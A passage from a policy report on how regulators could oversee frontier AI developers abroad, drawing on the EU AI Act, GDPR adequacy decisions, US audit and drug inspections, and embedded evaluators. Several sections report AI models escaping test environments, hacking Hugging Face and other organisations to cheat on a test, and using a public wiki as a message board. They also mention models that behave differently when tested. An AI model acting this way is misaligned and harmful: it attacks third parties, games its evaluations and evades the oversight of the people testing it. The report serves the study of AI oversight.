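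The Commission sent the other set of requests, which concerned copyright, to more than 30 developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions. These requests are an early test of whether the EU can get information about training that took place abroad. If a developer does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the developer risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

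By October the AI Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after deciding that the documents they had provided voluntarily were not enough (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests followed a series of incidents in which the companies' models had broken into other organisations' computers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

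On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had threatened stronger action in September, when another spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

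### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious test of the Act's reach began in July 2026, before the Commission could enforce it. Two OpenAI models, including one called Sol, escaped from a secure test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test they were taking (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Anthropic also disclosed that a model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

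Article 2 poses a difficulty for the Commission because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report in which the lawyer Barry Scannell said, "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that the developer had put into service.

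An anonymous Commission official said the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU. The official's reasoning resembles the effects basis for jurisdiction, under which international law permits a state to make rules about foreign conduct that affects its territory. But the Act must contain such a rule, and Article 2 does not clearly cover a model that causes harm in the EU without anyone supplying it or using its output there.

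The exemption has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. An escape happens outside the laboratory, but the exception does not cover it because it is not a planned trial.

The Commission has a better argument if the developer sells the model in the EU, at the time or later. It told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. On this reading, careful testing is a condition of sale, much like respecting copyright during training, and the developer must be able to show that it managed the risks from the start. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption still makes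 this uncertain, and the argument would not work for a model never offered in the EU.

A developer that sold nothing in Europe could let a model break into a European company without breaching the AI Act. National laws against hacking might apply, but the Commission would have no product or provider to act against. The main lesson for a treaty regulator is that its conditions of sale should cover accidents during testing, and that it needs another legal basis for binding developers that sell nothing in its member countries.

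The incidents also showed how much the Commission depends on developers to report them. Soares writes that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had not filed a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. OpenAI did report that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, but Regnier would not say when the report arrived. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

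### Delays and a small staff

The Commission also has few people to check what developers tell it. Shortly before enforcement began, Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times counted about 40 in the AI safety unit in late September. These staff oversee dozens of developers and some of the most complex software in the world. Outside experts can help, and by September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. In an open letter in November, campaigners and researchers complained about this and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

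Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raised a further problem with Soares. A developer told to withdraw a model could reply that it had fixed the fault or had already replaced the model. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a careful investigation may end after the model has left the market. Pandit suggested that regulators specify what they might require in the meantime, such as cutting a model's access to the internet until the developer has fixed the fault.

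A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for standalone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as the surgical robot. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and many were slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be the single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

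### How the Act differs from a treaty scheme

The Act is EU legislation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states without separate ratification. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, can change it for the whole market at once. The AI Omnibus, for example, delayed the high-risk rules and added the ban on sexual images. Amendments to the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, bound only the countries that ratified them. A single legislature can raise standards faster as models improve, but companies that want weaker rules also need to persuade only one legislature.

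The EU does not certify countries under the Act, so a developer that complies can sell its models in the EU even if its own government does not regulate AI. It could not do this under the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose. But the Act puts little direct pressure on the developer's government to regulate, because passing a similar law would not give its companies easier access to the EU market. A small exception is that testing bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU can carry out some of the assessments for high-risk products.

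The Act also imposes its duties directly on the developer. The Commission can question and fine a foreign company without asking that company's government to act, but that government has made no commitments, not even to help with an inspection.

A group of treaty members would find it harder to act as the EU does. The Commission enforces one set of rules on general-purpose models through one office, across a market of about 450 million people. Twenty independent countries would each have to pass a law and decide when to exclude a model, and a developer could look for the most lenient country. To match the EU, they would have to give a common body power over access to their markets, which the IAIO would not have.

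## What do the EU's data-protection adequacy decisions show about approving whole countries?

The AI Act regulates companies rather than their governments, but the EU has been approving whole countries for personal data protection since 2000. An adequacy decision is the European Commission's finding that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. These decisions are the closest working example of country certification. The United States has been the hardest case, gaining approval three times and losing it twice.

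### Rules for companies and rules for countries

The GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) reaches beyond the EU in two ways. Article 3 applies the law directly to a company with no office in the EU if it offers goods or services, even free ones, to people there or monitors their behaviour there. If our developer lets people in Lyon chat with the hosted model, it must follow the GDPR when handling their data, whatever its own government requires. That duty can be hard to enforce, as European regulators found when they fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company.

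Article 45 lets the EU approve a whole country through an adequacy decision. If a French hospital sends patient records to the developer's servers for the hosted model to summarise, it is exporting personal data. EU law has restricted such exports since 1995 so that companies can't escape its privacy rules by moving data abroad. If the developer's home country has an adequacy decision, the hospital can send the records as freely as it could send them to Germany. Otherwise it needs another legal basis for the transfer. Approval of the country doesn't exempt the developer from Article 3, so both sets of rules can apply to it.

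### How the EU approves a country

The GDPR's *Chapter V Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations* requires the Commission, before approving a country, to consider its privacy law, its respect for human rights, its public authorities' access to data, and whether people can enforce their rights in practice. The Commission must also consider whether an independent regulator enforces the rules and what international commitments the country has made. It can approve a single territory or industry as well as a whole country. Its approval of Canada, for example, covers only recipients subject to the country's main privacy law for private companies.

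The GDPR requires an "adequate" level of protection. In 2015 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted "adequate" to mean "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own protection. A country can use different laws and institutions if they protect people about as well in practice.

A University of Groningen textbook describes four steps to an adequacy decision. The Commission proposes it, the European Data Protection Board (which brings together the national privacy regulators) gives a non-binding opinion, representatives of the member states approve it, and the Commission adopts it. The Commission must then monitor the country and review the decision at least every four years. If protection falls below the standard, the Commission must amend, suspend or repeal the decision as far as necessary, and it can do so immediately in urgent cases.

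### What companies can do without an approved country

CNPD, Luxembourg's data-protection regulator, lists fifteen approved countries and territories, including Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Most of the world, including China and India, is not on the list. A company in an unapproved country can still receive European data under Article 46 of the GDPR, usually by signing standard contractual clauses with its European customer. The Commission writes these clauses, which commit the company to protecting the data. Multinational groups can instead adopt binding rules for all their offices, and the GDPR also provides for codes of conduct and certification.

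Christakis, Propp and Swire write in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that most data transfers to the United States use standard clauses, even though the country has an adequacy decision. People whose data a company mishandles can enforce the clauses themselves. European regulators supervise the exporter, which must stop sending data if the recipient can't keep its promises.

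But a contract can't bind the recipient's government. If intelligence agencies can secretly demand the hospital's records, the developer can't promise to refuse. The Court of Justice held in 2020 that exporters using the clauses must check whether the destination country's laws allow the recipient to comply with them. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta 1.2 billion euros for sending Facebook users' data to the United States under such clauses.

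Certifying individual AI firms would have the same weakness. Even if a developer passed every safety test, its government might still be able to order it to hand over the model or supply a version without safeguards.

### Three agreements with the United States

The first American framework, Safe Harbor, began in 2000. Companies publicly promised to follow privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, could punish those that broke their promises. The EU's approval covered only the companies that signed up, and the same has been true of both later frameworks. The American system therefore combines country certification with a light form of firm certification.

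In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how much data American agencies were collecting from technology companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's regulator about Facebook's transfers, and the case reached the Court of Justice. The court struck down Safe Harbor on 6 October 2015, in the judgment known as *Schrems I*. It objected to the agencies' broad access to data and to the lack of any legal remedy for Europeans.

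In 2016 the Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, which added an ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The court struck down Privacy Shield too, in *Schrems II* on 16 July 2020. American surveillance still went further than EU law allowed, and the ombudsperson was not independent of the government and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

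President Biden went further in October 2022 by signing Executive Order 14086, which limits electronic surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate for listed purposes. The order also created a two-stage complaints system, which the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) describes in a 2025 statement. A civil liberties officer in the office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates each complaint. The Data Protection Review Court, a tribunal within the Justice Department, can then review the officer's decision. Its judges come from outside the government, and the attorney general can remove them only for reasons such as misconduct. The Commission approved the resulting Data Privacy Framework in July 2023, and more than 3,700 organisations had joined it by November 2026.

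But Congress had still passed no general privacy law, and the new tribunal rested on an executive order and a regulation instead of a statute. Christakis and colleagues explain why the tribunal was not created by statute. To sue in an ordinary federal court, a person must show a concrete injury, which is hard for someone who cannot find out whether an agency read their emails. A statute creating a special court would have led to lawsuits over whether Congress could protect its judges from dismissal.

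The United States therefore changed how its intelligence agencies treat foreigners' complaints, partly to keep data flowing from Europe. This is strong evidence that conditions on access can influence even national security policy. But the change took two court defeats and more than twenty years, and a later president can undo it.

### Is American oversight still independent?

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, to annul the 2023 framework. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected the whole case on 3 September 2025. It relied partly on the review court's power to check surveillance after it happens, as King & Spalding's *Framework Intact, For Now* (2025) explains.

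The General Court judged American law as it stood when the Commission adopted the decision in 2023. EU Law Analysis (2025) calls this a departure from earlier judgments, which were based on the situation at the time of the appeal. The date mattered because American oversight had weakened since 2023. Latombe appealed, and the Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

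One weak point is PCLOB, an agency that Executive Order 14086 encourages to review the complaints system every year. President Trump removed several members in early 2025, leaving only Beth Williams, who had served in the Justice Department during his first term. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and a district court ruled their removal unlawful in May 2025. The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended that ruling in July. The case was still unresolved in November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with them.

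The board needs three members to conduct business. LeBlanc told Tech Policy Press that Williams could make statements as an individual but could not issue reports for the board. A spokesperson said that the staff could still publish reports under rules the board adopted in October 2024, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). In April 2026 officials were reviewing how the United States handled complaints from the EU (Newman (2026), in *Handling of EU data-transfer complaints under review by US oversight board*), but without the independent, bipartisan board that was supposed to carry out the review.

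The FTC has also lost its independence. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners without giving a reason. The European Commission's 2023 decision had relied on a law that allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The European Data Protection Board's chair pointed this out a month later and asked the Commission to assess whether the ruling affected the framework (Talus (2026), in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by Schrems's privacy group noyb, counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and calls for an orderly withdrawal.

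Officials on both sides told a conference in November that the framework was safe. Alex Greenstein, who runs it for the US Commerce Department, said the FTC could still punish companies that broke their promises, and that most complaints should be settled before they reached the agency. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said its assessment was continuing. These replies show that the FTC can still act, but under the GDPR the Commission must also consider whether the regulator is independent.

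The review court may be safer. Schrems argues that it is independent only because of an executive order, which the president can change at any time. Christakis and colleagues, who defended the design in 2022, reply that the Supreme Court limited only what Congress may impose on a president, so the executive may still bind itself. They add that the Supreme Court expressly left open how its ruling applies to judges outside the ordinary federal courts, and that the Justice Department must follow its own regulation until it repeals it through a public procedure. Their reading of the ruling is persuasive. But the president can revoke the executive order by signing another, so the review court will stay independent only as long as the White House wants the framework to survive.

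In August Schrems said a new legal challenge was in preparation. By 19 November nobody had filed it, and the framework was still in force.

### Countries that changed their laws

South Korea shows more clearly how the prospect of approval can shape a country's laws. Its talks with the Commission had stalled over the independence of its privacy regulator, because a government ministry held many of the enforcement powers. In 2020 South Korea made the regulator an independent agency, as the Commission had asked, and gave it those powers. The Commission approved the country in December 2021. The government had other motives too, since the same reform made it easier for Korean companies to use data with names removed, which industry wanted.

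Japan made a narrower change. Before its approval in 2019, it adopted supplementary rules for data from the EU, requiring companies to treat information about a European's sexual orientation or trade-union membership as sensitive. The rules did not protect Japanese people's own data in the same way. A country seeking AI certification might similarly require safety tests only for models that its developers export. Members could prevent this by certifying a country only if its rules covered every frontier model developed there.

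A country can also change its law after approval, as Britain did. The Commission approved Britain in 2021, when its privacy law was still almost the same as the EU's. Britain then passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which civil-society groups warned would weaken privacy safeguards. The Commission extended its approval for six months to study the act, then renewed it in December 2025, concluding that protection was still essentially equivalent to the EU's (European Commission, *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow*, 2025). According to the UEA Law School, the European Data Protection Board wanted close monitoring of several points, including changes to how Britain runs its privacy regulator.

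The British approval expires on 27 December 2031 unless the Commission renews it, while the American one has no expiry date. A country whose approval expires has to show that it still qualifies, whereas an open-ended approval lasts until somebody persuades the Commission or a court to end it. An AI regulator would probably want terms much shorter than Britain's six years, because a law written for the models of 2020 would have been badly out of date by 2026.

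### Lessons for certifying countries on AI

The Commission could compare foreign privacy laws with an EU law that dated from 1995 and that judges had interpreted many times. AI regulators have no comparable standard and would have to keep revising any they wrote. They would also have to judge how governments behave, not just companies. Both *Schrems* judgments concerned American surveillance, although Schrems had complained about Facebook. An AI regulator that ignored a state's power over its developers could miss the most important risk. Even under a plan limited to civilian AI, like Trager and colleagues', a government could take a certified company's model for military use.

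Courts have been the most effective check on the Commission. The Commission, the American government and thousands of companies wanted to keep Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, but the courts struck down both in cases that began with one complainant. An international AI regulator would lack this check unless its founders gave a court the power to annul certificates and let outsiders bring cases. Even then, the process might be too slow for AI, since Safe Harbor lasted fifteen years and Privacy Shield four. A court could shorten the delay by suspending a doubtful certificate while it considered the case.

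The Commission's treatment of different countries suggests that politics matters a great deal. South Korea had to make its regulator independent before it was approved, while the United States has so far kept its approval even though the FTC has lost its independence. The Commission can point to legal differences between the two, including the other ways the United States handles complaints. But many European companies store their data with American cloud providers, so withdrawing approval from the United States would harm Europe far more than refusing South Korea did. The members of an AI treaty would be similarly tempted to be lenient with any country whose models their hospitals and companies relied on.

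The contractual fallback makes it easier to reach a strict decision. When the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, companies could switch to standard clauses, with more paperwork and legal risk. If country certification had been the only route, the judgment would have cut them off completely, and judges might have hesitated to impose it. The fallback also means an unapproved country loses less, so it has less reason to change its rules. But Japan and South Korea both changed theirs for an approval that mainly made transfers cheaper and more certain, so countries may respond to a benefit much smaller than access to the whole market.

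An AI treaty could copy this arrangement. Developers in approved countries could sell after a routine check, while those elsewhere could sell only after full testing of each model, at their own expense. A careful developer in a non-party country would keep its customers, and its government could still save it money by seeking approval. That saving probably would not persuade the United States or China to seek approval, because their largest developers could easily pay for the tests.

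### Why it is easier to control exports of data

The EU can enforce its data rules against a party inside its own territory. When the French hospital sends records abroad, the GDPR makes the hospital responsible for having a legal basis for the transfer. If the developer's country loses its approval and no other basis is available, France's regulator can order the hospital to stop sending records and fine it if it refuses. The regulator can do this without having to find the developer, question it or collect money from it.

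Online access to a model often involves no such exporter. When people in Lyon type their own details into the hosted model, they deal directly with a company abroad. EU regulators don't count this as an export, so the rules on approved countries don't apply. Article 3 still applies, but it puts the duty on the foreign developer, which may have no assets in Europe.

Members of an AI treaty could match the data rules more closely by putting the duty on business customers such as hospitals, which national regulators could inspect and fine as they do now for data exports. Enforcing the duty against millions of private users would be much harder.

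Data rules have even less effect on the open-weight model. A hospital that downloads the model and runs it on its own computers sends no patient records abroad, so the developer's country doesn't need an adequacy decision.

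## How can a regulator check a firm in a country it may not enter?

A French regulator can enter a French hospital and check which records it sends abroad, but it needs the consent of the developer's government to inspect the developer's offices, even if the developer invites it in.

Regulators usually make inspection a condition of sale and treat a refusal as a failure to meet it. The regulator then has to prove only that it was unable to check, not that the product is dangerous. American law applies this rule to company audits and medicines.

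### Audits of Chinese companies

A company that sells shares to the American public must have an auditor check its accounts. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors, including foreign ones. China, unlike other countries, long refused to let its audit firms share their papers with foreign regulators (Fried and Groswald Ozery, 2024, *The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable (HFCA) Act*). The board did no inspections in China for well over a decade, according to Cooley PubCo, a blog on company law, while Chinese companies kept selling shares in New York.

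The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 set a penalty for this refusal. PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains that the board must determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from fully inspecting audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, then identifies the companies that use those auditors. Under the original law, the SEC had to ban trading in a company's shares once it had identified the company for three consecutive years. The penalty therefore falls on the listed company, even if the company and its auditor were willing to allow inspections.

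The board ruled against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. Jia and Simon's *US, China Agree on Protocol for American Accounting Regulators* reported that the board signed an access agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry on 26 August 2022, when about 200 companies faced possible delisting. The agreement let the board choose firms and audits without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete audit papers and interview the firms' staff. More than 30 of the board's employees then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, where they examined eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, according to Caproasia's *United States Accounting Board Secures Full Access to Inspect China Firms* (2022).

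In December 2022 the board announced that it had complete access and withdrew its two findings from 2021 (Compliance Week, *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*). Congress cut the time limit to two years that same month, and the board's chair, Erica Williams, welcomed the change (PCAOB, 2022).

The first inspection reports, published in May 2023, found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. That November the board fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. It was still using its access in July 2025, when it revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm over audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies (Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025)). Some senators still had doubts, and a letter that month from the Office of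 Senator Rick Scott (2025) asked the SEC for a briefing on access to information about Chinese companies. The law remains in force, so if China obstructs inspections again, the board can make a new finding, which would start the two-year period.

Deloitte's *PCAOB Secures Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Firms* (2022) quotes Williams as saying the access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created". Williams had an interest in praising the law, but the timing supports the claim. China had refused access for more than a decade and gave way within nine months of the board's finding.

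The threat didn't work on every company. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, said they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited the cost of staying and low trading in their American shares, but their audit papers were also among those the Chinese government had most reason to protect. An AI developer with close ties to its country's armed forces might likewise leave member markets before any inspector arrived.

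The time limit would also need to be much shorter for AI. A developer that released a new frontier model every four months could sell six of them before a two-year limit ran out.

### Foreign drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives foreign factories no such grace period. Since 2012, US law has treated a drug as adulterated, and therefore illegal to sell, if the factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection or refuses to let inspectors in. The FDA can then stop shipments at the border without finding anything wrong with the drug. Under the agency's guidance, a factory can break the rule by keeping inspectors waiting without good reason, withholding records or forbidding photographs.

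The penalty applies to one factory, so a careful drug maker keeps its American customers even if a neighboring factory refuses inspection. The audit law can punish every company whose auditor is in the country concerned. This is the same choice as between certifying firms and certifying countries, and which is fairer depends on who is refusing. If the owner refuses inspection, it makes sense to exclude the factory. If a government has forbidden every factory to cooperate, excluding them one by one has the same effect as excluding the country.

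The FDA's main difficulty has been getting to the factories. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA might never have inspected almost 1,000 of about 3,000 foreign drug plants, or about a third, down from 64 percent in 2010. The pandemic then stopped most visits. In 2024 the Associated Press found that the FDA had not inspected about 2,000 of some 4,700 plants at home and abroad since before the pandemic. More than 340 of those 2,000 were in India and China.

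Foreign plants have also had more time to prepare for inspections. The FDA often gave them up to twelve weeks' notice, while its inspectors usually arrived at American plants unannounced. In May 2025 the agency said it would make more unannounced inspections abroad.

The FDA has also exempted some drugs from its import bans. In 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the agency had let in about 150 drugs or ingredients from banned factories since 2013, mainly to prevent shortages. Members of an AI treaty could reduce the temptation to make such exceptions by requiring inspection before a product's first sale, when nobody yet depends on it.

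An AI regulator would learn less from a single visit than the FDA does, because a drug factory makes the same pills by the same process for years, while a frontier developer may change its models and safeguards every few weeks.

### What a regulator can learn without entering

Much of the evidence about an AI model can cross a border without an inspector crossing it the other way.

| What the regulator wants to know | What it can do from outside | What it could still miss |
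|---|---|---|
| How a released model behaves | Send it test requests, or download and run it | Behaviour that changes when the model detects a test |
| What the model could do without safeguards | Test a less restricted version under the developer's supervision | Any version the developer doesn't offer |
| How the developer manages risk | Read its documents and question staff by video | Whether staff follow the written procedures |
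| How much computation a training run used | Compare the developer's figure with its chip purchases, power supply and satellite pictures of its data centres | How the developer divided its chips between runs |
| What unreleased models do inside the company | Ask, and watch for incidents that become public | Almost everything else |

The open-weight model is the easiest of our developer's three products to test, although it is the hardest to keep out of a market. Anyone can download it, retrain it to remove its safeguards and measure the worst it can do. But such tests can be expensive. When OpenAI prepared its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, it ran the retraining experiments itself and asked outsiders to review its methods, because few organisations had the necessary equipment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this arrangement and reports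 that the reviewers' advice changed the final tests.

A member's laboratory can take the surgical robot apart, but with the hosted model, the regulator has to trust that it is testing the same version that customers use. Sending some tests through ordinary customers' accounts would help, because the developer would not know which requests came from the regulator.

Even thorough tests of a finished model come too late to catch dangers that arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests also miss risks that depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside the companies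 with the same access as employees. Apollo does this kind of work itself, but its argument about timing is hard to dispute.

The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, but it too depends on the developer's cooperation when the evidence is abroad.

### What companies have let outsiders see

Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting evaluators of this kind in late 2026. No law required them to, so their terms give a good idea of how inspection by consent works.

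Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team of six received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require the team to remove some sensitive information.

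This access produced findings that outsiders could not have reached. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. The report had concluded that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

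Readers could not check most of the reasoning behind METR's related study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators wrote that they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster, which is a commercial reason for removing it, and also a safety reason if faster competitors make AI more dangerous.

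A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the missing evidence in November. On 4 December Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide it or the unredacted report. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. This was only a request from a foreign parliament, and Anthropic had nothing to lose by refusing. If its sales in Britain had depended on its answer, it would at least have had to weigh that revenue against keeping the information secret.

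OpenAI offered less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September, after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published its terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and says they don't amount to employee-like access:

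- Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to study OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask for redactions. Transluce may say if these affected its conclusions.
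- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit for a treaty regulator, because those are the models it can't test from outside.

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

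Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

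These terms are still better than those of a year earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI's contracts required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing anything. When four companies let METR study their internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each could redact information or withdraw at any point.

China gave the American audit inspectors much more access than OpenAI gives its evaluators. The inspectors chose what to examine, read complete papers and could question any of the audit firms' staff, while OpenAI's evaluators need permission for each of these. The most likely reason is that about 200 companies stood to lose their American listings, whereas OpenAI would lose only some goodwill if it ended its evaluators' access.

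### Would inspectors leak secrets?

The developer's government could object, as Trager and colleagues anticipated, that foreign inspectors would pass its companies' secrets to rivals. China had a similar worry about state secrets in audit papers. The 2022 agreement partly addressed this by letting inspectors view some sensitive information, such as personal data, without taking copies.

Letting inspectors view material but not copy it would protect a model's weights, which are far too large to memorise. It would do little to protect training methods, because an inspector might easily remember an idea that took the developer a year of experiments to find. The objection that inspections expose trade secrets is therefore stronger for AI than for audits. It is weakest for tests of how a model behaves, since these need not reveal how the developer built it.

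One option, proposed in the IAIO plan, is to leave inspection to the home country's regulator. Medicines agencies already do this. Since 2019 the FDA has been able to rely on factory inspections by the regulators of all EU countries, after assessing each of them. This keeps a firm's secrets in its home country, but it requires a regulator there that is competent and willing to report its own country's leading company to foreigners. Competent regulators are scarce. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in testing AI and verifying compliance than in setting up institutions. It called for countries to coordinate verification. That is a hopeful sign because many Chinese companies and institutes contributed, though the report doesn't represent their government's position.

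A neutral country could inspect instead. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that because the United States and China can't credibly verify each other's AI, technically capable third countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India can gain influence by certifying it. This is plausible for a developer whose government distrusts the treaty's leading members. But all three countries depend on the United States, China or both for trade or security, so a government that feared leaks might doubt that they could resist pressure to share what they learned.

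The third option is a private evaluator that both the developer and the members accept. This is probably the easiest option for American developers, because organisations such as METR already work inside them. Rules on staff can also limit leaks, such as the conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods in OpenAI's terms. A Chinese developer would have more reason to refuse an American evaluator, so members would need to approve others.

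Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on private evaluators' opaque judgment, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. An FDA inspector compares a factory with written manufacturing rules, but an AI evaluator often has to form an opinion. If the evidence behind that opinion stays secret, a developer's rivals can't tell whether the evaluator was too lenient.

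Members could deal with part of this by having a second evaluator judge the redactions. METR did something similar when it read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed whether the company's reasons for removing text were sound (METR 2026). Members could also refuse to accept an evaluation if the developer chose the evaluator's staff, or if the evaluator could not report every request that the developer turned down. If the evaluator reported that the developer had refused an important request, members could keep the model out until the developer complied, much as the FDA can block imports from a factory that refuses inspection.

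## How can a regulator shut out a firm that has no office or assets in its territory?

A fine may achieve little against a developer that keeps its staff and money in its own country, because the courts there would have to collect the fine, and they rarely do that for a foreign regulator. To exclude the developer, members therefore depend on the companies inside their borders that connect it to its customers.

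### Why a foreign fine can be uncollectable

American courts have long refused to enforce other governments' fines and penalties, though they can enforce foreign judgments on private debts. If a French court orders an American company to pay a French supplier $1 million, the supplier can ask an American court to enforce the judgment. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*, 38 states and the District of Columbia have adopted one of two model laws that create a presumption in the supplier's favour. Both model laws exclude fines and penalties. The United States has also signed two conventions on court judgments but ratified neither.

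There are a few exceptions. Some treaties on criminal cooperation provide for enforcing fines, and since 2000 the US attorney general has been able to ask a court to enforce certain foreign confiscation orders. Neither is likely to help a regulator collect a fine from an AI developer.

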